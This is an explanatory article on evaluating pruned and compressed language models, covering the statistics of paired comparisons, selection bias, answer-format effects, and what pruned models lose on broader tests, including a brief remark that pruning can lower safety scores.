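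Suppose that, out of n questions, the pruned model gains c that its parent got wrong and loses b that its parent got right. The gain in accuracy is (c − b)/n. If the cut makes no difference on average, each changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c) / n.

For example, suppose a parent model answers 760 of 1,000 questions correctly and the pruned model answers 780. If the pruned model got 60 questions right that the parent got wrong, and 40 wrong that the parent got right, the standard error of the difference is 1 point. Two equally accurate models would then produce a lead this large by chance only 3% of the time. If those counts were 160 and 140, the accuracies would be the same, but the standard error would be 1.7 points and the probability 14%, so the probability can't be calculated from the accuracies alone.

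In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted McNemar's 1947 test for paired results to compressed language models. They calculate that with typical figures (50% accuracy and 10% of answers changing), treating the scores as independent overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. Even if pairing reduced the standard error that much on AIME, the 5.6-point gain would be only about one standard error.

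An unchanged model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Tiny rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and software, can change a long answer. Moving the model to an older type of chip raised its score on one benchmark by 0.53 points. A lead of half a point, such as the one on LiveCodeBench, can therefore arise without any change to the weights.

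Kübler and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been pruned (2:4) and distilled. Its overall accuracy was 30.1%, against 32.7% for its parent, a loss of about nine standard errors. Yet 21% of its answers had switched between right and wrong, with about 11.8% of the questions lost and about 9.2% gained. Selecting only the gains would therefore give a list of more than 2,000 questions on which it beat its parent, even though it was clearly worse overall.

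Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft had drawn attention to such changes two years earlier, in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), and named them flips. They removed more and more of the last layers of Llama 2 13B, and separately pruned it with Wanda. In both experiments, accuracy on MMLU changed little at first while the number of flips rose steadily.

Gains and losses nearly cancel even though each question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues found that models are less confident in their wrong answers, so those change more often. When they quantised Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, 5.0% of its correct answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect ones. At these rates, a model that first got half of 1,000 four-option questions right would lose 25 correct answers and change 66 incorrect ones. If a third of those 66 became correct, it would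 gain 22. If it first got only 40% right and the rates stayed the same, it would lose 20 and gain 26. A weak model can therefore score slightly higher after compression without becoming more capable.

Later measurements support the view that compression affects close decisions much as random noise does. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 19 models with 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies, including pruned ones. Where the original model's two most likely tokens were nearly tied, compression typically pushed towards a switch in 50.4% of cases and away from one in the rest. Most methods disturbed these decisions about as much as random weight changes with the same overall effect, while layer removal disturbed them slightly less.

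Flips also weaken claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 comparisons between quantised models and their parents. In 145 of them the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Singh calculates how many questions it takes to show that two models are within a margin m of each other, when a share d of answers flips:

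n = (2.486 × √d / m)²

The constant is set for a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a match and an 80% chance of confirming a true one. With the typical flip rate of 12% and a margin of two points, the test needs 1,855 questions. A benchmark of 30 or even 268 questions is far too small to show that a pruned model matches its parent to within two points.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

Standard errors apply to a comparison chosen before anyone has seen the scores. If engineers try many ways of pruning a model and report the best result, they are selecting partly for luck, which the standard error doesn't account for.

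Suppose that removing any one of a model's 32 layers leaves its true accuracy at 76%, and that engineers score each of the 32 pruned models on a separate set of 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 500), or 1.9 points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.07 standard errors above the mean. The best pruned model would therefore score about 80%, an apparent gain of four points due to chance alone.

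In practice, all 32 models answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. If each cut flips 6% of the answers, the standard error of a pruned model's lead over the parent is √(0.06 / 500), or 1.1 points. The best of 32 would then lead by about 2.3 points, or less if different cuts flip the same answers. Testing the selected model on new questions removes this bias, and its expected lead falls to zero because its luck on the first set does not carry over.

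Selection bias can enter at every step of TALE's search, which removes layers by trial and error. Half of its 36 gains are smaller than four points. If the gains were measured on the same questions that guided the search, the absence of losses adds no evidence, because the search can always return the intact model. On fresh questions, 36 gains out of 36 would be overwhelming evidence of a real improvement, so it matters that TALE does not clearly describe its test set.

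Naim and colleagues report five runs with different random seeds, and the results vary little. The standard deviation for Llama on GSM8K-Hard is 0.3 points. If each run had used a new sample of 500 questions, the standard deviation should have been about 2.2 points. The seeds evidently changed something other than the questions, so the small variation does not rule out a lucky choice of questions.

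TALE's consistent choice of layers to remove is better evidence against chance. For Llama on GSM8K-Hard, it chose the same layers with 200 validation questions as with 1,000. If the layers were interchangeable, the choice would often change with the sample, although overlap between the samples may explain some of the agreement.

Selection can also occur among training attempts and saved versions of a model. In their appendix, Ryskulov and colleagues list 11 attempts to retrain the compressed 120-billion-parameter model with ordinary training instead of distillation. Each score is the best that any saved version reached on that benchmark, so one attempt's scores may come from several versions. On LiveCodeBench, four attempts beat the parent's score reported in the main text, but none beat the one reported in the appendix. On GPQA Diamond, one of the 11 attempts beat both of the parent's reported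 scores. It scored 73.74, against 72.73 for the higher of the two, a lead of two questions out of 198.

Engineers who prune with calibration data can also pick a lucky sample of it. A similar problem appears in quantisation, where Singh compared two competing methods using five random samples from the same calibration text. Changing only the sample reversed the ranking of the methods in five of eight comparisons.

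Picking the largest gain from a table of benchmarks is also a form of selection. NVIDIA's gain on HumanEval is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gain that large less than 1% of the time on one benchmark chosen in advance, but about 6% of the time on at least one of nine benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues correct for this with a "max drop test". They simulate coin tosses for the changed answers on every benchmark, record the largest drop, and repeat this many times to see how often chance matches the observed drop. They test for losses, but the same method works for gains.

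### Gains from the form of the answer

A program has to find a model's answer before it can mark it. One common method avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options. Another has the model write a response and searches the text for an answer, so a model that gives the correct option the highest probability can still fail if the search doesn't find that option in its response.

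The scoring method can affect a model's result more than pruning does. Naim and colleagues tested the unpruned Llama 3.1 8B on WinoGrande with two methods. It scored 75.9% when the program compared the probabilities of the possible answers, and 53.8%, barely above chance, when the model had to write its answer. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed only one token of output, so a response that began with anything but the answer counted as wrong. They preferred written answers because comparing probabilities gives credit for answers that the model might never produce. That concern is reasonable for someone deploying the model, but scores for written answers combine knowledge with the ability to follow a format.

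Singh found an even larger effect on the mathematics test GSM8K. Changing the rule that extracts the final answer raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 23.2% to 56.6%, though the model and its output stayed the same. Changing the extraction rule can therefore raise a score by more than the 20 points that TALE gained by removing a layer of Llama.

That 20-point gain is too large to come from sampling error or from choosing which of 32 layers to remove, but the answer format could well explain it. The problems are GSM8K questions with more than five premises. Naim and colleagues told the model to show its complete reasoning and calculations, then write the final number after four hash signs, all within the 200-token limit. Removing a layer could raise the score by making the model's solutions shorter or its use of the hash signs more reliable, even if its reasoning did not improve.

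The unpruned models' scores also suggest a problem with this test. For both splits of the questions, the table compares their scores on GSM8K-Hard with those on ARC-Challenge, where the answer is a single letter.

| Unpruned model | GSM8K-Hard, first split | GSM8K-Hard, second split | ARC-Challenge, first split | ARC-Challenge, second split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 | 15.1 | 79.4 | 75.9 |
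| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.8 | 7.9 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.0 | 11.2 | 76.2 | 72.2 |
| Lucie 7B | 32.0 | 14.2 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

Scores barely moved on ARC-Challenge, but every model lost at least half its score on GSM8K-Hard. Qwen's score fell 36 points, about seven times the standard error of a score near 40% on 89 questions. Either the second set of problems was much harder, or the prompting or scoring had changed.

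Other published results give more reason to doubt that the low scores measure mathematical ability. Singh's two 4-bit versions of Qwen 2.5 7B solved about 74% of 1,000 ordinary GSM8K problems. GSM8K-Hard is a harder selection, but it is hard to believe that the full-precision model could solve only 8% of it. The intact Llama's score rose to 60.67% with eight worked examples, which supports the same conclusion because the examples show the model what a finished solution looks like.

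Most of the 20-point gain therefore probably came from questions the parent could already solve but did not answer in the required format. This is not certain, because worked examples can improve reasoning as well as format. Naim and colleagues could settle the question by reporting how many of the parent's failures hit the token limit or lacked the hash signs, and by rerunning both models with a much higher limit.

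They do report that removing two layers raised Llama's score on ordinary GSM8K from 43% to 58.5% in a standard evaluation program, so the effect does not depend on their own software. But that program also has to extract a number from written text, and Singh found the 33-point difference between extraction rules in that same program.

Damage more often makes a model worse at following a format. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including random layer removal and pruning with Wanda and SparseGPT, and asked for the same answers in several formats. When a moderately damaged model had to write its answer twice in a fixed template, 83% of its errors broke the template, and 79% of those responses still contained the correct answer. Strict scoring would record a large loss of knowledge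 when the model had mainly lost the ability to follow the template. A cut that happens to improve format-following, as removing Llama's third layer may have done, would make the model appear to have gained knowledge.

Some apparent losses also look like effects of the answer format. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removing eight attention layers from Qwen3 4B lowered its accuracy at classifying film reviews by 13 points, but removing 16 lowered it by less than 4. Removing more layers is unlikely to restore a lost ability to judge reviews, so the cuts more likely shifted the model's bias between the two labels.

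### Gains that survive these checks

If a gain persists on new questions and under different scoring methods, it is hard to attribute to chance or answer format. Repeating a run with new seeds helps only if the seeds change something that could have produced the gain.

TALE's best candidate for a real gain is Llama's improvement on the BIG-Bench test of true-or-false logic, which was 8.4 points on both splits. When the prompt included worked examples, the gain on GSM8K-Hard disappeared, but this one was 13.6 points, which would be about 3.6 standard errors even if the test had only 250 questions. It is still unclear whether the cut improved the model's logic or corrected a tendency to say "true" or "false" too often. A breakdown of its errors would show which.

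The smaller multiple-choice gains also have some support. Naim and colleagues scored Llama by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options, so it did not have to write anything. After pruning, its score rose from 77.2% to 81.6% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.4% to 87.6% on BoolQ. Answer format cannot explain these gains, but selection could still explain part of them if the final questions were also used to choose the pruned model.

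*TAPIOCA* (2026), a follow-up to TALE, applies the same search to a small transformer trained to infer linear functions with coefficients between −1 and 1. When the validation problems used that range, removing any layer reduced accuracy. When they used a wider range, the search found layers whose removal improved accuracy. If the gains came only from luck in picking the best of many cuts, they should have appeared in both cases.

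*TAPIOCA* reports the same pattern for fine-tuned models: removing layers gave no gain on data like the fine-tuning data, but consistent gains on data that differed from it. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that TALE improved Llama even after fine-tuning on the tested task. Three of those four gains were under two points, which is about what selection can produce, and the fourth, 8.2 points on GSM8K-Hard, may amount to only seven questions. *TAPIOCA* supports a narrower claim, that removing layers can help a model with inputs unlike those it was trained on. An unfamiliar prompt or answer format may be one such input. If so, the format effect would partly overlap with a real effect of the cut.

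## What pruned models lose when the tests are broader

A pruned model can score higher than its parent on one test and much lower on another. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and retrained the rest. The pruned model reached 104.9% of its parent's score on WinoGrande, but only 41% on HumanEval+, a stricter version of the programming test HumanEval.

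### Layer pruning and written answers

Shrestha and colleagues examined how much performance an engineer with one 80 GB graphics card could recover after removing layers from a model. They took four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and removed either the layers whose output was most similar to their input or the layers at the end. They then fine-tuned each pruned model on its intact parent's answers to 50,000 to 90,000 prompts. This simple form of distillation, which uses the parent's text instead of its probabilities, worked better than fine-tuning on the answers supplied with the same prompts.

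The best pruned version of Llama kept 91% of its parent's score on average across seven multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 62% across four that require a written answer. Of those four, it kept 86% on news summaries, 72% on GSM8K, 48% on the programming test MBPP+ and 41% on HumanEval+.

More training did not close the gap. In one experiment, the researchers retrained all the remaining weights on the parent's solutions to GSM8K training problems, then tested the models on GSM8K. At its best, the pruned Llama reached 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for its parent, and the pruned Qwen 2.5 7B reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. In another, they trained the pruned Qwen on about ten times as much general data, and its average retention on the written tests rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%.

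Long answers are harder partly because errors accumulate. When a model writes out a solution, each token becomes part of the input for the next, which does not happen on most multiple-choice tests. A model with a 0.1% chance per token of making an error that ruins the solution will get through 200 tokens without one 82% of the time. At 0.5% per token, that falls to 37%.

Accumulated errors cannot explain all of the loss. Shrestha and colleagues gave the models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only whether the correct digit was the most likely next token. Qwen's accuracy fell from 96% to 37% after pruning, and retraining raised it only to 74%.

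They also had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained version. Pure arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23, while reasoning errors stayed almost level, at 67 and 66. But the pruned model gets far more problems wrong, so its reasoning also got worse. It kept about a third of its parent's score and fails on roughly 71% of problems, compared with 11% for the parent. At those rates, reasoning errors rose from about 7% of all problems to 47%, and pure arithmetic errors from 1.5% to 16%.

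Large losses can remain even after much longer training. Sreenivas and colleagues made NVIDIA's publicly released Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and distilled it on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned this model on answers generated by its parent and measured 23.9% on GSM8K, or 49.2% of the original performance. On MBPP+ it kept 34.3% of the original performance. The GSM8K figures imply an original score of about 49%, so the comparison is apparently with Llama before instruction training.

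Shrestha and colleagues warn that this is not "a clean causal comparison" with their own experiments, because the size of the cut, the choice of layers, the data and the training all differ. NVIDIA also reported stronger results after further training stages that the public model did not go through.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger) gives a better-matched comparison, between the same model and a version that NVIDIA made narrower instead of shallower. Both have the same parent, nearly the same size and the same distillation procedure. On MMLU the shallower model scored 60.9 and the narrower one 58.0, against 61.4 for the instruction-tuned Llama. On GSM8K they scored 30.0 and 51.6, against Llama's 76.8. MMLU alone would therefore understate how much Llama's performance depends on the half of its layers that were removed.

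### Removing experts or merging them

The choice of test also affected whether it seemed better to remove a mixture-of-experts model's less useful experts or merge them into others by averaging. Early comparisons, which relied on perplexity and multiple-choice tests, favoured merging. Lasby and colleagues added tests of written output and found that removal usually did better.

Their method, REAP, removes the experts whose weighted output is smallest on average. The score for expert j is

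Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) · ‖fⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens x that the router sends to it,

where gⱼ(x) is the gate value and ‖fⱼ(x)‖ is the norm of the output. The expert i that replaces expert j has a gate value no larger than gⱼ, so the error from the substitution is at most gⱼ(‖fⱼ‖ + ‖fᵢ‖). Since expert i varies from token to token, the score uses only the part of the bound that engineers can measure in advance.

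Suppose a generalist expert handles 1,000 tokens with an average weighted output of 0.2, and a specialist handles 20 tokens with an average of 2. Summing the contributions gives scores of 200 and 40, so the specialist would be pruned. REAP scores experts by their averages, so it would prune the generalist instead.

The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with half as many experts and no retraining. The merged model comes from HC-SMoE, which groups experts with similar outputs.

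| Test | Full model | Merged | Pruned with REAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 72.1 | 54.2 | 50.3 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 72.8 | 85.7 |
| Programming | 55.8 | 36.4 | 54.1 |
| Creative writing | 81.1 | 0.8 | 71.8 |

Perplexity and multiple-choice tests measure the probabilities a model assigns to finished text. Lasby and colleagues suggest that an average expert may be good enough for that. When the models had to write, the merged ones repeated themselves more, and their probabilities moved away from the parent's faster as the answer grew longer. But another merging method, M-SMoE, scored 72.5 on creative writing, slightly above REAP.

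No single pruned model achieved all the scores in the last column. Lasby and colleagues calibrated separately for mathematics, programming and creative writing, so each score shows how much ability a model can keep when the people pruning it know the task in advance. When they calibrated on general web text instead, programming accuracy collapsed, in several cases to zero.

REAP can also remove more of a model's knowledge than other pruning methods do. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compares it with a method that removes parts of experts, with each keeping 75% of GLM-4.7-Flash. The two pruned models scored within 1.2 points of each other on programming, but on MMLU the REAP model scored 61.6 and the other 69.4. Deeper cuts can also damage a model's writing. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a reasoning model that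 fell into repetitive loops after losing three-quarters of its experts, and attributes the loops to the pruning rather than to the 2-bit quantisation used with it.

### Wins that came with losses

Lasby and colleagues also pruned Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters, and here the pruned versions sometimes scored higher than the full model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the full model solved 55.4%, compared with 58.0% for the version with a quarter of its experts removed and 57.6% for the version with half removed. Both leads are smaller than one standard error.

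The losses on other tests were larger. On tasks that require calling tools over several turns, the score fell from 35.5 to 26.3 with a quarter of the experts removed and to 16.4 with half removed, even though the calibration data included tool calls. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed after the smaller cut but fell from 78.0 to 64.3 after the larger one.

Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) report a more convincing gain in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*. They removed a quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-20b without retraining it. For each of six subject areas, their method, MESA, calculates how much of the routing weight a proposed cut would remove. It then raises the scores of the experts that serve the worst-affected area, proposes a new cut, and repeats the process. The table compares MESA with REAP on six of the paper's eleven benchmarks.

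| Benchmark | Parent | MESA | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.5 | 65.5 | 47.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| MMLU | 84.0 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.5 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| WinoGrande | 76.8 | 69.6 | 78.4 |

The four-point gain on GSM8K is more than three standard errors on a test of 1,319 questions, so it is unlikely to be chance. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues think the model improved because pruning sends tokens to fewer, more capable experts, although a change in answer format could also have raised the score. But the same model scored below its parent on nine of the eleven benchmarks. The drop on AIME is only four problems out of 30 and could be chance, but the 4.5-point drop on MMLU is too large to be chance on a test of about 14,000 questions.

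Perplexity was misleading for choosing among these cuts. Removing experts at random lowered it from 126 to 41, an apparent improvement, but gave the lowest GSM8K score of all, 78.5.

*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in a much smaller model. Narrowing the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.2 1B by 40% raised its instruction-following score from 10.4% to 15.2% but lowered its scores on MMLU and GSM8K. The parent model had not been trained to follow instructions, so the gain starts from a low score, with about 90% of items failed.

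### Pruning, quantisation and distillation on the same tests

Von Rad and colleagues compared three ways to shrink a model across more than 40 datasets. For pruning, they zeroed half the weights with Wanda or SparseGPT, without retraining. For quantisation, they included AWQ and GPTQ, which store weights in 4 bits. For distillation, they used the two Minitron models and Low-Rank Clone, which compresses the parent's matrices while training on the parent's outputs. The table gives each result as a percentage of the parent's score.

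| Parent and method | Knowledge | Multilingual | Reasoning | Instructions | Safety | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | | |
| Pruning: Wanda | 84 | 68 | 40 | 73 | 101 | 84 |
| Pruning: SparseGPT | 86 | 74 | 48 | 88 | 101 | 93 |
| Quantisation: AWQ | 100 | 96 | 87 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Quantisation: GPTQ | 100 | 90 | 81 | 89 | 84 | 97 |
| Distillation: Minitron, fewer layers | 92 | 66 | 47 | 49 | 86 | 84 |
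| Distillation: Minitron, narrower layers | 95 | 65 | 61 | 45 | 84 | 79 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | | | | | | |
| Pruning: Wanda | 90 | 93 | 79 | 84 | 77 | 97 |
| Pruning: SparseGPT | 93 | 94 | 76 | 69 | 78 | 96 |
| Quantisation: AWQ | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 102 |
| Quantisation: GPTQ | 99 | 96 | 99 | 91 | 87 | 103 |
| Distillation: Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 94 | 57 | 91 | 72 | 102 |

Quantisation kept the most ability and saved the most storage. It reduced Llama from 15 GB to 5.4 GB, while the Minitron models took up about 8.5 GB and the version of Llama with half its weights set to zero still took up 15 GB.

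The percentages make damaged models look better than they are on multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options earns 25%. With Wanda's stricter 2:4 pruning pattern, Llama scored 27.6 on MMLU, barely above chance, which is still 45% of its parent's score. The reasoning column has the same problem. Llama's 40% under Wanda is the average of 25% on GSM8K, 25% on MATH-500 and 70% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test on which the pruned model scored slightly below chance.

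The instruction scores for the Minitron models need similar care. Shrestha and colleagues note that the released depth-pruned version had not yet been trained to follow instructions, whereas von Rad and colleagues used instruction-tuned parents. The missing training could therefore account for much of the drop in instruction scores.

Part of the damage to reasoning came from the calibration data. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with mathematics and science problems, the GSM8K score of Llama pruned with SparseGPT rose from 36.9 to 55, still well below the unpruned model's 76.8.

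Across 17 combinations of model and method, robustness to noisy or unfamiliar input closely tracked how much ability a model had kept, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but for safety the correlation was only −0.04. The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless ones. Pruning left Llama's safety score intact but cut Qwen's by more than a fifth.

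A high safety score does not always mean that a pruned model has kept its judgement, since a model too damaged to write a useful reply cannot give harmful help either. This may be why Qwen scored higher on safety after pruning with the stricter 2:4 pattern than after the milder cut (89 against 77 with Wanda), even though the 2:4 pattern did more harm to its reasoning. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot infer a pruned model's safety from its accuracy.

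### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression largely preserves factual recall. That seems to contradict Mistral's losses on TriviaQA and an older experiment designed to isolate recall. In that experiment, reported in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Jin, Clement and colleagues pruned four OPT and LLaMA models with SparseGPT and measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

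| Task | Source of the answer | Removable weights |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a supporting passage | Prompt or memory | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with a supporting passage | Prompt or memory | 60% |
| DisentQA, with a passage that contradicts the facts | Prompt | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from 32 examples | Prompt | 60% |

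Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs more parameters to store more facts, but can process whatever the prompt contains with a fairly small set of parameters. They also found that feed-forward blocks matter more for recall than attention does. Pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights in LLaMA-13B lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights did.

Some pruned models beat the original models when the prompt contained the answer. Pruning improved OPT-30B's score by 9.7% on DisentQA, where the model has to answer from a false statement in the passage rather than from what it learned in training. Pruning may have helped by making the model forget the true answer.

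In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to zero half the weights of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its score halved, from 13.3 to 6.7, on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require recalling several facts. Scores fell proportionally much less on logic problems that state their premises (79.8 to 71.6) and on puzzles about sequences of events (99.9 to 97.6).

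However, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 65.6 to 23.3, although those problems also state everything the solver needs except general mathematics. Having the information in the prompt seems to protect a model's performance when the answer is short or the deduction simple, but not when the problem requires a long calculation. This fits the collapse on GSM8K that both von Rad et al. and Shrestha et al. observed.

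The apparent disagreement about recall comes mostly from how the questions are asked. The "knowledge" tests of von Rad and colleagues list the possible answers, so the model only has to recognise the right one. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the same questions with and without listed answers. They kept the questions that the intact model got right both ways, then zeroed half its weights with the pruning method Wanda. On 12% of these questions in English, and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from the list but no longer wrote it when there was no list.

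The correct answer had usually only slipped down the ranking, with its first token typically third or fourth. When the model always wrote its most likely token, pruning cut accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. When Wen and colleagues randomly sampled ten answers per question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. A user who gets one answer would still notice the loss. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer too.

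The prompts in that experiment included a passage containing the answer, so the experiment shows a gap between choosing an answer and writing one but does not directly test memory. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) finds the same gap for remembered facts in unpruned models. Fine-tuning on a specialist subject lowered a model's TriviaQA score from 65.0 to 44.0, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed steady. Some of the recall that pruned models lose may therefore disappear during retraining rather than pruning.

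### When a specialist is enough

In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, choosing them with REAP and calibration data that was 70% code. The model's score on HumanEval+ rose from 89.0% to 89.6%, but its perplexity on general conversation rose by 131%. Jha calls this "the intended trade, not a defect", because a programmer who wants a coding assistant may not care whether it can still chat or recall unrelated facts.

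This is a fair answer to anyone who faults a coding model for forgetting trivia, but it supports only the claim that the pruned model is as good as the original for a particular job. Jha attributes its 0.6-point lead to noise. Any claim that the pruned model is better overall would also have to account for its lost conversational ability.

Even the narrower claim depends on how well the tests cover the work the model will do. On MBPP+, another set of short Python problems, the same model's score fell from 77.2% to 72.8%, a statistically significant loss, so half the experts were redundant for one programming benchmark but not for the other. The same risk applies on a larger scale to the pruned Kimi-K2, since a programmer who uses it as an agent may need the multi-turn tool use it lost as much as the bug-fixing it kept.

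The best way to choose the experts for a specialist model also varies with the model being pruned. REAP beat a simpler score based on routing weight by 2.4 points on Qwen, but the simpler score did better by 12.8 points on Google's Gemma 4 26B.

Jha also compared the specialist with a quantised version of the full model. At about 13 GB, the full Qwen model fits only at 2 bits per weight, and the pruned version beat it on HumanEval+. With room for 3 bits or more, the quantised full model was at least as good at programming and still had its experts for other tasks.

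## How much of a trained language model is redundant

Part of a model is redundant if engineers can remove it without a measurable loss on a stated set of tests. When engineers find that a large part is redundant, many people call the model over-parameterised, which can mean any of three things:

- the model has more than enough capacity to fit its training data;
- it has more parameters than it needs to carry out what it has learned;
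- it had more parameters than it needed to learn it.

Pruning a model without loss is direct evidence only that the model is larger than it needs to be to do what it has learned, and only for the abilities tested. Suppose two channels in a feed-forward block end training with identical input weights. An engineer can delete one and add its output weights to the other's, and the model will compute exactly what it did before. This works whether the model fits its training data well or badly. It does not show that a model trained with one channel fewer would have learned the same behaviour, because the remaining weights came from training the larger model.

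The share of a model that engineers can remove also depends on their method. *SparseGPT* (2023) reports that removing the smallest weights from OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, caused a significant loss of accuracy once more than 10% of the weights were set to zero. The SparseGPT method could zero up to 60% for a comparable rise in perplexity. A successful cut therefore gives a minimum for how much of the model is redundant, and a better method may raise that minimum.

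### Capacity to fit the training data

The idea that large networks have spare capacity is closely tied to double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises as the model starts to fit accidental details of its training examples. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every example, then often falls again as the model grows further. A common explanation is that a model with barely enough parameters can fit the data in only a few ways, most of them contorted, while a larger model can fit it in many ways and training tends to find a smooth one.

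Whether a model is past the double descent peak depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much data a transformer can hold in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised is the mutual information between the dataset and the trained model, or how many fewer bits are needed to encode the dataset using the model. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Double descent began just as the dataset outgrew the model's capacity.

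At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B could memorise about 29 billion bits. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Much of that text is predictable from general patterns, but LLaMA-7B's perplexity of 5.68 on held-out text means that each token still carries, on average, about 2.5 bits that the model cannot predict. At that rate, fitting 15 trillion tokens exactly would take 37.5 trillion bits, about 1,300 times the capacity of Llama 3.1 8B.

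The calculation is rough, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B is far too small to fit its training data, so it is not over-parameterised for that purpose. It may still be over-parameterised for a small fine-tuning set, since 29 billion bits would cover more than 10 billion tokens at the same rate. A model that is too small for its training data can also still contain layers that contribute little to its output.

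### Layers that make small changes

In 2024, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* drew wide attention to how many layers a language model can lose. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed the block of consecutive layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, then briefly fine-tuned the remaining model on at most 328 million tokens. Llama 2 models kept most of their MMLU accuracy until 45% to 55% of the layers were gone, when it fell abruptly to chance. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% for the first-generation Qwen models.

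Other measures worsened from the first cut. After fine-tuning, the loss on ordinary web text rose steadily as more layers were removed, and Llama 2 70B lost accuracy on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Gromov and colleagues concluded that either training makes poor use of the deeper layers, or the shallower layers hold most of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that training makes poor use of the deeper layers because of Pre-LN, a standard design in which each block reads a copy of the residual stream rescaled to a standard size, then adds its output to the unscaled original. The sum grows with depth but the blocks' inputs do not, so later outputs tend to be small compared with the sum. If every layer added an independent vector of length 1, the sum after n layers would be about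 √n long. The fourth layer's contribution would then be half as long as the sum, and the 64th layer's an eighth.

Their mathematical argument concerns how strongly the final output responds to a change in the first layer's input. They show that this response is at most

(1 + A/σ₁ + B/σ₁²) × (1 + A/σ₂ + B/σ₂²) × … ,

with one factor per layer. Here σₙ is the standard deviation of the values entering layer n, and A and B are constants. If σₙ grows exponentially with depth, the later factors quickly approach 1 and the product stays below a fixed limit, however many layers the model has. Those later layers pass their input on almost unchanged. If σₙ² grows only linearly, there is no such limit. The proof allows both cases and assumes independent, normally distributed weights and vectors, so it shows how deep layers could become ineffective but not that they do in a real model.

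The experiments are more persuasive. When Sun, Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, the deeper layers mattered least. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises after each block instead of before it, the early layers mattered least. BERT differs from the others in many ways, so the researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised, and found the same contrast.

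They then tried a remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input to layer n by 1/√n. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50 after 20 billion tokens of training. In the 130-million-parameter model, removing deep layers reduced accuracy more with the scaling than without it.

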